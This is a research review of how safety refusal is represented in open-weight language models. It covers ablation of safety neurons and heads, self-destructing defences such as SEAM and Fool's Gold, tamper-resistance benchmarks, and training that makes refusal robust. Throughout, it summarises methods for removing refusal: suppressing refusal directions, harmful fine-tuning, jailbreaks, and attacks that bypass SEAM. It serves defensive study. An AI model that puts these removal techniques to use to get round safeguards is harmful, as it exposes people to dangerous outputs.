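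Two groups tried the reverse experiment, keeping a small circuit and disabling the other candidate components. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports that 0.32 per cent of the attention heads and 1.38 per cent of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were enough to keep the attack success rate at zero. The circuits that Yu and colleagues isolated refused every harmful request, although the full models had refused fewer than half.

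That improvement may mean that the stripped-down model refuses everything because it can no longer produce any other response. A safety function has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so an isolated circuit preserves it only if the model would still answer the harmless ones. These experiments also keep a whole circuit rather than a single component, so they do not test for obligate dependence.

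### A refusal in several layers

Disabling the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B cut the score that favors refusal by 64 per cent, but the model still rarely complied with harmful requests. Disabling 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the score by 0.2 per cent. The intact model usually said it could not assist. Without the 50 neurons, it instead responded to 296 of 520 harmful requests with a warning, for example that the act was illegal and unethical. It complied with three, adding a disclaimer each time. The warnings persisted even with 500 neurons disabled.

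*Perturbation Probing* interprets this to mean that safety training added a thin layer of stock refusals over a sturdier habit of warning about harm, which the model learned in pretraining. If so, the stock refusals can fail as a whole while the warnings remain. A test that counts only stock refusals would then record a collapse of safety, even though users would still see the warnings.

The paper contains an apparent example of that mistake. In a separate test on 16 prompts, disabling the top 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals (86 per cent) into what the paper counts as compliance, and disabling 1,000 turned all 14. That 86 per cent is more than a hundred times the rate of three failures in 520 (0.6 per cent) found with nearly the same ablation. The separate test used different prompts and short replies, and it seems to have sorted the replies only into refusals and compliance, so it may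 have counted warnings as compliance. A claim that refusal "collapsed" means little without the rule for scoring a reply.

Different kinds of refusal also rely on partly different components. Of the 50 neurons that ranked highest for prompts about suicide, 66 per cent were also in the general set. Disabling the general set made the model refuse 7 of 17 suicide prompts that it had previously answered unclearly, so the disabled neurons had apparently been softening its replies. If the components of refusal can work against one another, identifying them is not enough to show that they form a module.

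### Whether there is a safety module to find

A module needs a boundary, so if safety has its own region inside a model, researchers who use different examples to look for it should find roughly the same region, and that region should do little besides safety.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. Training moves a model's weights in some direction in a space of very many dimensions, and a subspace is a set of such directions. The paper's candidate was the set of main directions in which a model's weights had moved during alignment or safety training.

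They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. If the candidate subspace were specific to safety, it should have contained a larger share of the change from training on harmful answers than of the change from training on mathematics. The shares were about equal. Keeping only the part of each change inside the subspace also tended to preserve more of its effect, whether better mathematics or more harm, than keeping a random part of the same size, though often only slightly more. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls.

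Next they fine-tuned on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were harmful, and removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical skill. When they compared the main directions of the different changes, harmful fine-tuning resembled mathematical fine-tuning more than it resembled a reversal of alignment training. They also compared the internal activity that different prompts produced, and found that two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently resemble each other more than they resembled mathematics problems.

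Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that safety is entangled with general learning. Their evidence is strong against a broad region reserved for safety, at least one that linear methods can find, but weaker against a narrow one. Their overlap score averages over all the main directions, so if two subspaces have 100 directions each, a single direction found in only one changes the score by about one percentage point. A difference that small could go unnoticed in these comparisons, yet suppressing one refusal direction can be enough to stop refusals, even in a model that has several.

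In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) proposed that a real safety region of a model's parameters should meet three conditions: changing it changes safety, changing it leaves other abilities intact, and different safety datasets identify the same region. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the first two. Li and colleagues tested the third by applying each of four published methods to ten datasets. The methods look for safety in individual weights, neurons, whole layers, or the small add-on matrices that developers use for fine-tuning.

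Li and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of components in all ten regions by the number in at least one, so perfect agreement gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 for methods based on individual weights or neurons, and from 0.01 to 0.45 for the add-on matrices. They could not reproduce the published result for whole layers.

These figures are less bad than they sound, because a component is excluded from the common core if it is missing from just one dataset's region. Suppose that 80 per cent of each region is common to all ten and the rest is unique to that region. The measure is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29. So a score near the bottom of the range is compatible with a large shared core, though it doesn't prove there is one. Ten small regions chosen at random would share almost nothing.

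The more damaging finding is that much of the core consists of general components the model needs to understand any request. When Li and colleagues removed the components that also mattered for ordinary requests, agreement between the ten datasets fell sharply, from 0.62 to 0.16 for the neuron method on Llama-2-7B. Agreement also depended on the choice of data. Nine of the datasets came from one source. For the neuron method on Llama-3-8B, adding the last of those nine to the comparison lowered agreement by about 3 per cent, while adding the one from elsewhere lowered it by 24 per cent.

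When Yu and colleagues repeated their search for a refusal circuit in Llama-3-8B at the same training stage, the circuits from separate runs had an average overlap of 26 per cent. They interpret this as redundancy. But if two circuits were true backups, the model should still refuse when one is disabled, and in the pretrained models disabling a single circuit ended nearly all refusals. The circuits may depend on a few shared components. The search also favored sets whose removal makes the model comply, so it would tend to find components whose removal blocks every route to refusal. Disabling one circuit and then testing the remaining parts of the other would help show whether the circuits are true backups.

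The evidence for a common mechanism is better for producing harmful answers than for refusing to give them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced a model's ability to answer harmful requests, even when it could not refuse. Removing weights chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights chosen for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly overlapped with those chosen for trivia. Removing random weights of similar size or the next-ranked weights did not have the same effect.

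This design is closer to that of the yeast studies because the researchers chose components using one kind of request and then predicted the result on another. The separation appeared mainly in models that had undergone alignment training, and it grew gradually as one model, OLMo-3-7B, was trained. But Orgad and colleagues also removed the chosen weights together, and they describe the set as necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. The set is a mechanism that safety training appears to have isolated, rather than the safety function itself.

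### What ablation cannot show

An ablation shows how a model behaves immediately after a loss, before anything can adapt. Further training can change the result in either direction. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability they had removed, so the knowledge must have survived. Wei and colleagues instead held the weights most important for safety fixed and fine-tuned the rest of the model on ordinary examples. With 100 examples, the attack success rate reached 94 per cent with no weights fixed and 89 per cent with about two-thirds fixed, so refusal mostly disappeared even though its supposed components were unchanged. They suspect that fine-tuning created new routes around the fixed weights, much as a bypass mutation lets a yeast cell do without a gene.

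Compensation can also be immediate. Li and colleagues suggest that when researchers disable or freeze one safety region, other neurons may take over its function.

General damage to a model can look like a change in safety. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without sparing those that ordinary tasks need, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 58 to about 35 per cent. Guessing would score about 37 per cent, because three of the tasks offer two possible answers and the others usually four. They counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked the usual phrases of refusal, so a model that produced only nonsense would fail every safety test.

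Huang and colleagues used a second model to judge whether each reply was harmful, which has the opposite bias. As they disabled more heads in Qwen-7B, it began to reply that it was not sure what the user meant. Such replies made up 4 per cent of the total with 100 heads disabled, 36 per cent with 150 and 46 per cent with 200, by which point many of the models' outputs were very short or incoherent. A judge looking for harmful content would pass most of these replies, so safety would seem to recover as the model broke down.

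Comparing the damaged model with one that has lost random components helps to separate a loss of safety from a general loss of ability. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, both models scored 69.2 on multilingual mathematics, and they scored 65.3 and 66.1 on image understanding. The large difference in safety was therefore not a by-product of a general loss of ability.

Deletion experiments can't show what happens when a part is corrupted rather than missing, and this is their hardest limit to work around. Geneticists know the difference from dominant-negative mutants, in which a faulty protein interferes with the normal version. Suppose a protein complex has four identical subunits, and a cell makes equal numbers of good and faulty copies. If the copies mix at random and one faulty copy ruins a complex, only one complex in 16 works. If the faulty gene were deleted, the cell would make only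 the good copies and have half the usual number of working complexes, so the faulty gene does more harm than a deleted one.

Neurons can behave in a similar way. In Qwen3-4B, silencing the 50 neurons mostly changed the model's wording, and it still warned about harm. But when the researchers copied the activity of those neurons during a harmful request into six harmless ones, the model refused all six. The test used only six prompts, and the error it caused was excessive refusal. Still, Huang and colleagues found that prompts written to get around refusal weakened the contribution of the leading safety heads without removing any of them. Ablation can identify components worth protecting, but it cannot rank them by how much damage a false signal from each would do.

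### Different models, different patterns

How closely refusal resembles a yeast complex depends on the model. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) disabled growing shares of the highest-ranking components in each model's safety circuit and measured how often the model stayed safe under an automated attack:

| Model | Intact (per cent safe) | 1 per cent disabled | 3 per cent disabled | 5 per cent disabled |
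|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 75 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | 54 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral | 51 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 55 | 19 | 12 | 9 |

Llama 3 lost nearly all its protection at the first step, while Llama 2 lost it gradually. *From Detection to Refusal* concludes that the circuits are not redundant. That conclusion is too strong, because even the smallest step disabled many components at once. The four neurons in Qin and colleagues' experiment would also have looked indispensable if nobody had tested them separately.

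The effect of disabling neurons also depends on the model's architecture. Disabling the top 50 neurons cut the refusal score by 61 per cent in Qwen3-4B, by 39 per cent in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. *Perturbation Probing* suggests that later parts of Gemma-2 cancel out what its neurons contribute to refusal. The method found no vulnerable neurons in Gemma-2-9B, but other components of that model may still be vulnerable.

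The biological pattern holds in a weak form for several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models: removing a small share of their components disables most of their refusal behavior. Llama 3 is the closest match and Qwen3-4B, with its layer of warnings, is one of the poorest. The strong form, in which the members of an independently defined group are either all individually necessary or all individually dispensable, has not been proven for any of these models. The experiments cover open-weight models, most of them small, and outsiders cannot repeat them on a hosted model without access to its weights.

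Host dependence, or whether a model needs its safety functions to keep working, is easier to judge. Llama-2 lost much of its protection in Wei and colleagues' experiment but kept most of its accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B also lost much of its protection in Shi and colleagues' experiment but kept its mathematical ability. Ordinary training will not make a model stop being useful when its refusals are gone, so a developer who wants that will have to build it in.

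## Making a model useless once its safety is removed

A developer who releases an open-weight model cannot stop people from removing its refusals, but might be able to arrange for the model's abilities to disappear with them. That would be host dependence, built in on purpose. The case for it has five premises:

1. Whoever strips the safety from a model wants its abilities.
2. If the abilities go too, there is little to gain.
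3. Developers can train such a tie into a model.
4. The tie survives determined tampering.
5. It does not harm legitimate users.

The fourth premise is doing much of the work, and it has the weakest support.

### What an attacker stands to gain

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates what an attacker gains from removing a model's safeguards. It multiplies the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks by the share of openly dangerous requests the model complies with. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 70 per cent of the questions right and complies with 10 per cent of the requests scores 0.07. If someone removes its refusals and it then complies with 95 per cent, it scores about 0.67. The difference between the two scores is the "safety gap", which widened with size in Llama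 and Qwen models of 0.5 to 405 billion weights.

Refusal training keeps the product of compliance and accuracy low by keeping compliance low, whereas a self-destructive model would lose accuracy as soon as its compliance rose.

The first premise does not cover everyone who weakens a model's safety. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TAMPERBENCH* that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models answer harmful requests more often, and people who weaken safety this way by accident have no use for a dangerous model. Some harms also take little ability, so a model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry could probably still write threats.

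The second premise depends on what else the attacker can do. If one copy collapses, the attacker can try another method on the original download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even tampering that runs for thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker can also switch to a model without the defence. Self-destruction therefore denies an attacker only the defended model's advantage over the best undefended one, which matters most for a developer whose open model is ahead of the others.

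### From blocked learning to collapse

Peter Henderson and colleagues introduced self-destructing models in 2023. According to *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), the aim was to find weights from which a model could still learn harmless tasks but would make little progress on harmful ones. Despite the name, such a model keeps its abilities when someone tampers with it, so *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) classes the method with those that block harmful learning. Wang and colleagues add that more intensive harmful training overcomes it.

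Later methods try to cause the collapse directly. With CTRAP, the developer trains the model so that, after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, it would answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. The developer hopes that real harmful fine-tuning will push the released model toward the same useless state.

With SDD, the developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. An attacker has to undo this training, which should damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. Token Buncher applies the idea to harmful reinforcement learning, in which an attacker rewards harmful replies instead of supplying examples of them.

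Wang and colleagues' own method, SEAM, makes the tie explicit by training harmful and harmless learning to pull the weights in opposite directions.

### How SEAM sets the trap

During training, a model's error on some set of examples depends on its weights. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *h* be the gradient for harmful examples and *b* the gradient for harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size *s* to reduce the error on harmful examples, the error on harmless ones changes by approximately

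−*s* × |*h*| × |*b*| × cos(*h*, *b*)

where |*h*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the gradients and the cosine runs from 1, when they point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite ways. Suppose both lengths are 1 and the step is 0.1. With a cosine of 0.5, the harmless error falls by 0.05, so the attacker's training slightly improves the model's ordinary work. With a cosine of −0.5, it rises by 0.05, and every step toward harmful answers costs some general ability.

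SEAM trains the model to minimize a sum of three terms:

unlearning + *α* × refusal + *β* × self-destruction

The self-destruction term is the cosine between the two gradients, so lowering it pushes them toward opposite directions. The unlearning term raises the model's error on harmful answers. This moves the model farther from what the attacker wants, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the unlearning term so that it doesn't wreck the model before an attack.

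The refusal term trains the model to decline harmful requests, but its main purpose is to preserve the model's usefulness. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved usefulness better than training on harmless answers, apparently because it stabilized the model's internal processing of harmful requests, which the unlearning term disturbed.

Wang and colleagues tested each term by leaving it out. Without the refusal term, the model did little better than guessing even before an attack. Without the unlearning term, the collapse was milder, and without the self-destruction term there was hardly any collapse. The weight on the self-destruction term, *β*, also matters. They set *α* to 1 and *β* to 0.01. When they made *β* a hundred times smaller, one strong attack produced a model that was both harmful and nearly as capable as before.

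Minimizing the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, which is impractical. SEAM estimates them by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

The formula for the harmless error holds only for small steps near the released weights. As an attacker keeps training, both gradients change, and the mathematics does not guarantee that they stay opposed. Only an experiment can show whether the collapse continues past the first few steps.

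### What harmful training did to a defended model

In their default setup, Wang and colleagues defended Llama2-7b, a chat model with 7 billion weights, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. They measured ability as the average score on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would earn about 25. The defence lowered this average from 51.6 to 50.8. They measured harmfulness with a classifier that scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 100.

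In one experiment they defended the model using only seven of the 14 categories of harm in their dataset, then trained it on harmful examples from the other seven:

| Harmful training | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
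| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful and kept nearly all its ability, while the defended one did little better than guessing after the strongest training. When a similar attack destroyed another defended copy, it answered every request with strings of commas and small words such as "the" and "to". Wang and colleagues then tried to repair a destroyed model with 10,000 examples and 50 times as much computation as the original attack, but its ability score rose only from 24.5 to 25.8 at best.

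So the third premise holds in at least one form, because developers can train a model of this size to become useless under harmful fine-tuning, even when the harmful examples are of a new kind.

The weakest attack in the table succeeded by the rule Wang and colleagues use, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability is above 30. The attack left the model with a harmfulness of 11.7 and almost all its ability. Two Llama 3 models also met both conditions under attacks of medium strength, one with a harmfulness of 17.5 and an ability of 40.4, the other with 12.6 and 35.5. Their harmfulness was far lower than without the defence, when it was above 70 in both cases, but an attacker can choose a strength that works.

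Harmfulness scores also need careful interpretation once a model starts to break down. A defended Qwen model with 3 billion weights scored 52.5 for harmfulness after its ability score had fallen to 25.7. Wang and colleagues say that replies from models in this state carry no useful information, and judgments from a second judge, GPT-4o, supported this for Llama2-7b.

SEAM's developers acknowledge three limits. The method needs a set of harmless examples, and they tried only one source for these. They tested several attacks designed with SEAM in mind, but think someone might devise a better one that learns a specific harmful task while protecting the model's other abilities. They also lacked the computing power to test very large models.

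The last limit is serious because the safety gap grows with model size. The largest models in their tests have 8 billion weights, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model mentioned in *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), has 2.8 trillion.

### Removing refusal without setting off the trap

SEAM is designed to make a model lose its abilities when it undergoes harmful fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is only one way to remove a model's refusals. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked a SEAM-defended Llama model with 8 billion weights without retraining it. The attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests rose from 0–2 per cent to 73–96 per cent. The undefended model reached 85–97 per cent, so the defence made only a modest difference.

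Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. However, ten versions they had chosen in advance did almost as well.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness themselves. An attack of this type succeeded 99 per cent of the time on the original Llama2-7b and 98 per cent on the defended one. Further training on more varied refusals lowered the rate to 36 per cent, but it did so by making refusal harder to remove, not through the collapse. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also reports that a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard remained brittle under tampering that involves no training.

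SEAM therefore does not give a model host dependence, since a model that answers most harmful requests after losing its refusals has clearly kept some of its abilities. SEAM is closer to a defense against one way of removing safety.

An attacker who keeps the original download can try changes on new copies, discarding those that collapse, until one survives, much as the yeast researchers kept each strain alive on a spare gene until a bypass mutation appeared. The failed attempt to repair a destroyed model provides little evidence about this kind of search, which starts from a working model. An attacker who has read how the defence works can also look for changes that avoid it, whereas mutations in yeast arise blindly.

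### What independent tests found

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a standard set of tests, because the designers of each defence had been choosing their own attacks and measures. They applied nine kinds of tampering, including two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to 21 open-weight models. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that are compliant, specific and convincing.

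The worst case was above 0.74 in all 21 models. Tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave scores of at least 0.86.

The limit on lost ability makes this a good test of self-destructive defences, since an attack that makes the model collapse does not count as a success. But none of the 21 models had such a defence. Five had other kinds of added protection, and the rest had only their developers' usual training.

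In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, including SDD, to each of three models with about 8 billion weights. On two of the three, the SDD version's average harmfulness after deliberate tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, so attackers could evidently make those models harmful without triggering much of a collapse. They used the settings from SDD's original paper, and different ones might have worked better. But when they tuned two of the other defences, neither withstood a full-strength attack.

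The experiment also included TAR, which Wang and colleagues regard as an improved version of Henderson's method. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version released by TAR's designers did somewhat better in the worst case, but it scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the model without TAR. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM, CTRAP or Token Buncher.

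When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability the model could lose, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, which had no added defence, scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59. Heavy harmful training can evidently ruin a model even without a self-destruct defence. A collapse is therefore evidence for such a defence only if the undefended model survives the same training, as Llama2-7b did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

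Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, along with SDD and four defences that try to block harmful learning. They strengthened the attack only by giving it more time. In all 72 runs, across four models and three strengths of training, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That result is less damaging to CTRAP and SDD than it sounds. Both methods allow the model to become harmful but rely on its abilities failing at the same time, and in several of the 72 runs harmfulness did rise only as ability fell. The 72 runs show that the six defences did not keep models harmless, but CTRAP and SDD were not designed to do so.

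Zloczower and colleagues offer a more general explanation. The designer of a defence has to assume something about the attacker, such as the number of training steps, and nothing enforces the defence once the weights are public. An attacker who trains for long enough moves the weights out of the region the designer prepared.

They include SEAM in this argument but not in their experiments. Wang and colleagues' own longest runs suggest otherwise, since all of them ended in collapse, with harmfulness at 0.0 and ability at about 25. A shorter run of gentle training came closer to compromising the model, with harmfulness at 9.9 and ability at 39.2, just short of the threshold. It would be useful for someone who did not design SEAM to repeat these runs.

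Earlier defences have a poor record in this respect. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) found that small changes to the test set-up could make TAR and another defence, RepNoise, look much less effective than their designers had reported. Casper and colleagues write that designers often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more, while outside testers find resistance to several hundred training steps at best. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can only make this harder.

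On that view, the fourth premise is too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that tying a model's usefulness to its safety makes tampering slower or less reliable. How useful the delay is depends on the attacker, since a few extra hours of computing would deter a curious amateur more than a well-funded group.

Casper and colleagues see more promise in leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals exposes less. Filtering out whole areas of science has produced fairly durable safeguards in some studies, though an attempt on one OpenAI model did not work. Filtering seems to do little about simpler tendencies such as toxicity, and a filtered model can still use a dangerous document that someone gives it. But filtering doesn't rely on a self-disabling mechanism that an attacker might bypass.

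### The cost to legitimate users

A defence lowers a model's ability for everyone who uses it, including people who never alter it. SEAM lowered Llama2-7b's ability score by less than one point, but a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights dropped from 61.5 to 55.2 before any attack.

A different risk is that ordinary fine-tuning will set off the collapse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the defended Llama2-7b to judge the tone of film reviews, sort news stories, solve school mathematics problems and follow general instructions. It learned these tasks about as well as the undefended model. The largest gap was in mathematics, where it scored 17.3 and the undefended model scored 18.8.

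They also fine-tuned it on 2,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, which seemed more likely to damage its ability by accident. Its ability score rose slightly, from 50.8 to 52.4. In a separate test, the model still refused 98 per cent of unsafe requests, and its wrongful refusals of safe ones fell from 16 to 8 per cent.

Real datasets may contain harmful text that nobody noticed. When a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the defended model kept an ability of 50.8 and reached a harmfulness of 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. A developer who overlooked the harmful examples would therefore still have had a working model. The defense worked here by making the model resist those examples, not by making it collapse.

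It is harder to predict what would happen to a team with a good reason to train mostly on harmful text, such as writing realistic scam messages for staff training. SEAM responds to the direction in which the weights move, regardless of the team's purpose. The team might end up with a ruined model, and could not easily tell whether the defence or a mistake in its own code had caused the damage.

Partial damage may be worse than total collapse because people may not notice it. After one moderate attack, the defended Llama2-7b still refused in fluent English, but its ability score had fallen to 42.7. Anyone who downloaded that copy from a third party would get a model that responded politely but was wrong more often than it should be. A halt imposed from outside the model would at least be obvious.

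### Wrong answers instead of collapse

Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* makes a narrower set of abilities unreliable. It assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing a model's refusals, and trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests once that has happened. Computer security has long used this kind of defensive deception, including decoy documents and fake passwords planted for intruders to find.

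Russinovich trained each model under a simulated attack so that it would give wrong answers if it lost its refusals. Other parts of the training kept the unattacked model's refusals and harmless answers unchanged.

An experiment with a harmless behavior shows that such a tie is possible. While simulating the attack, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a fixed marker phrase. On new prompts, the model produced the phrase in 0.55 per cent of replies when intact and 99.98 per cent after a real attack. With ordinary training, it did so in 78 per cent of replies before the attack and 0.14 per cent after it. This supports the third premise better than SEAM does, because here the change in behavior follows the removal of refusal itself.

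Russinovich then tested the full defence on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. An AI judge looked for fatal flaws, meaning errors that would make a procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. In seven of the models, the judge found one in 51 to 90 per cent of answers after an attack, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20 per cent and failed the test. A human expert checked some of the verdicts and was stricter than the judge about answers it had passed. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit.

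An attacker does not need every answer to be right. Repeated attempts recovered a fully usable procedure for two of 24 test requests with Qwen3-14B, but for 15 with Qwen3.5-27B. Further training on another model's answers cut Qwen3-14B's share of fatally flawed answers from 83 to 30 per cent. The defence also does not help if someone persuades the intact model to answer, or if an undefended copy of the same model is already public. Russinovich therefore presents it as protection for first releases, against people with no other good source of the dangerous information.

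The defence avoids SEAM's indiscriminate damage to general ability. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, and an attacked model remained useful for most harmless work. However, even before any attack, the defended version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave specific wrong values in answer to harmless laboratory questions about five percentage points more often than the original.

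A wrong answer can also be dangerous, since a chemical procedure that fails may still injure the person who tries it. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9 per cent of the answers from defended models might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3 per cent of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

The people most at risk may be those who download a modified copy without meaning any harm, perhaps because they were tired of needless refusals. They would get confident falsehoods with no sign that they were false. Russinovich says developers would have to disclose the defence and make copies traceable to their source. Disclosure would also tell attackers that many of the model's answers are wrong, but not which ones.

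## Training several independent safety mechanisms into one model

Self-destructing models are meant to become less useful if an attacker removes refusal. The opposite approach is to make refusal harder to remove, by training a model so that no single internal component is necessary for it. Ordinary training doesn't check whether a model still refuses without one of its refusal components, but several groups have added that check to training.

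### Several directions but no backup

Suppressing one refusal direction can stop a model from refusing most harmful requests, even if the model has several such directions. Coalson and Hong estimated a model's main refusal direction by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. When they suppressed this direction in four models, the models answered between 60 and 92 per cent of harmful requests, compared with at most 2.5 per cent before.

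Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal, seem to exploit the same weakness. All six kinds that Coalson and Hong tried reduced activity along the main direction, by up to 83 per cent. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence that jailbreaks work by reducing this activity. When they reset it to its usual level for harmful requests, four kinds of jailbreak largely stopped working.

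### Training with one direction suppressed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues turned this finding into a training method, ReFAT. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, suppressing the model's refusal direction in some of the training. Because training changes the model, ReFAT re-estimates the direction every four steps. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, suppressing the direction produced harmful answers 53 to 93 per cent of the time before ReFAT and 10 to 21 per cent afterwards. After the same training without suppression, the rate was 44 to 70 per cent.

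*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a later method that estimates one direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it suppresses that direction in random layers and at random points in the text. Some training examples also begin partway through a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop and refuse even after it has started one. Attacks that suppressed the direction in Llama3-8B succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time before this training and 0.2 per cent after it. In Llama2-7B the rate fell only from 90 to 37 per cent.

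When training suppressed the direction with a probability of 0.3, the attack on Llama3-8B still succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time. With a probability of 0.5, it succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time in that set of runs. However, wrongful refusals rose from 20 per cent with no suppression to 28.5 per cent at 0.5 and 49.5 per cent when the direction was always suppressed.

When the same researchers recalculated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time. They report that the recalculated directions were unstable. Another possible reason is that a model trained without its latest direction can revert to an earlier one.

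### Ten rounds of suppression

Coalson and Hong's method closes off that retreat by keeping every earlier direction suppressed. It works in rounds:

1. Find a direction that causes refusal when strengthened and ends refusal when suppressed.
2. Suppress it together with all the directions from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests under that suppression. Alongside this, with nothing suppressed, train it to respond to 4,700 harmless requests much as the original model would.
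4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

The suppression in step 2 is a projection. Let *h* be the list of numbers that describes a layer's activity, and let *Q* be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the directions found so far. The method replaces *h* with

*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

at every layer and every position in the text. Suppose *h* is (3, 4, 5) and the first two directions lie along the first two axes. The result is (0, 0, 5), so the model can no longer use either direction, or any mixture of the two, to refuse. It has to use the third number. A real layer has thousands of numbers, so removing ten directions leaves plenty of room for new ones.

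The procedure resembles the bypass experiments in yeast, except that whenever the model develops another way to refuse, the next round removes it too.

Each model also generated its own training responses. When Coalson and Hong used ready-made responses instead, the attack success rate on one model was nearly twice as high, perhaps because the model was learning another model's style along with the refusals. They kept the version from the ten rounds that did best on 50 separate harmful prompts.

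### Results against jailbreaks

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion weights against six kinds of jailbreak. They also measured how many of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts each model answered.

| Model | Attack success before (per cent) | Attack success after | Harmless prompts answered before (per cent) | Harmless prompts answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2 | 1.0 | 72 | 46 |
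| Llama3-8B | 10.9 | 0.5 | 98 | 92 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9 | 1.1 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5 | 4.6 | 100 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 | 1.1 | 94 | 96 |

After training, the attacks succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time on average. Averages for four other defences ranged from 2.1 to 11.1 per cent, with DeepRefusal at 3.3. The tests were demanding because three of the six attacks searched for prompts that worked against the specific model being tested. The method also held up fairly well against repeated attempts. An attack that tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request succeeded 98 per cent of the time on the original Llama2-7B and 14 per cent on the retrained one.

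The best of the other defences was latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. Its attack success rate differed from the new method's by 0.44 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). LAT is not designed to build separate refusal mechanisms, so a low attack success rate is poor evidence that a model has them. The new method's advantage over LAT is clearer on harmless requests. Its models answered 88.5 per cent of these, compared with 77.6 per cent for LAT, with equal weight given to the set of 50 alarming prompts and the set of 1,000 ordinary ones.

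### Several mechanisms or several independent ones

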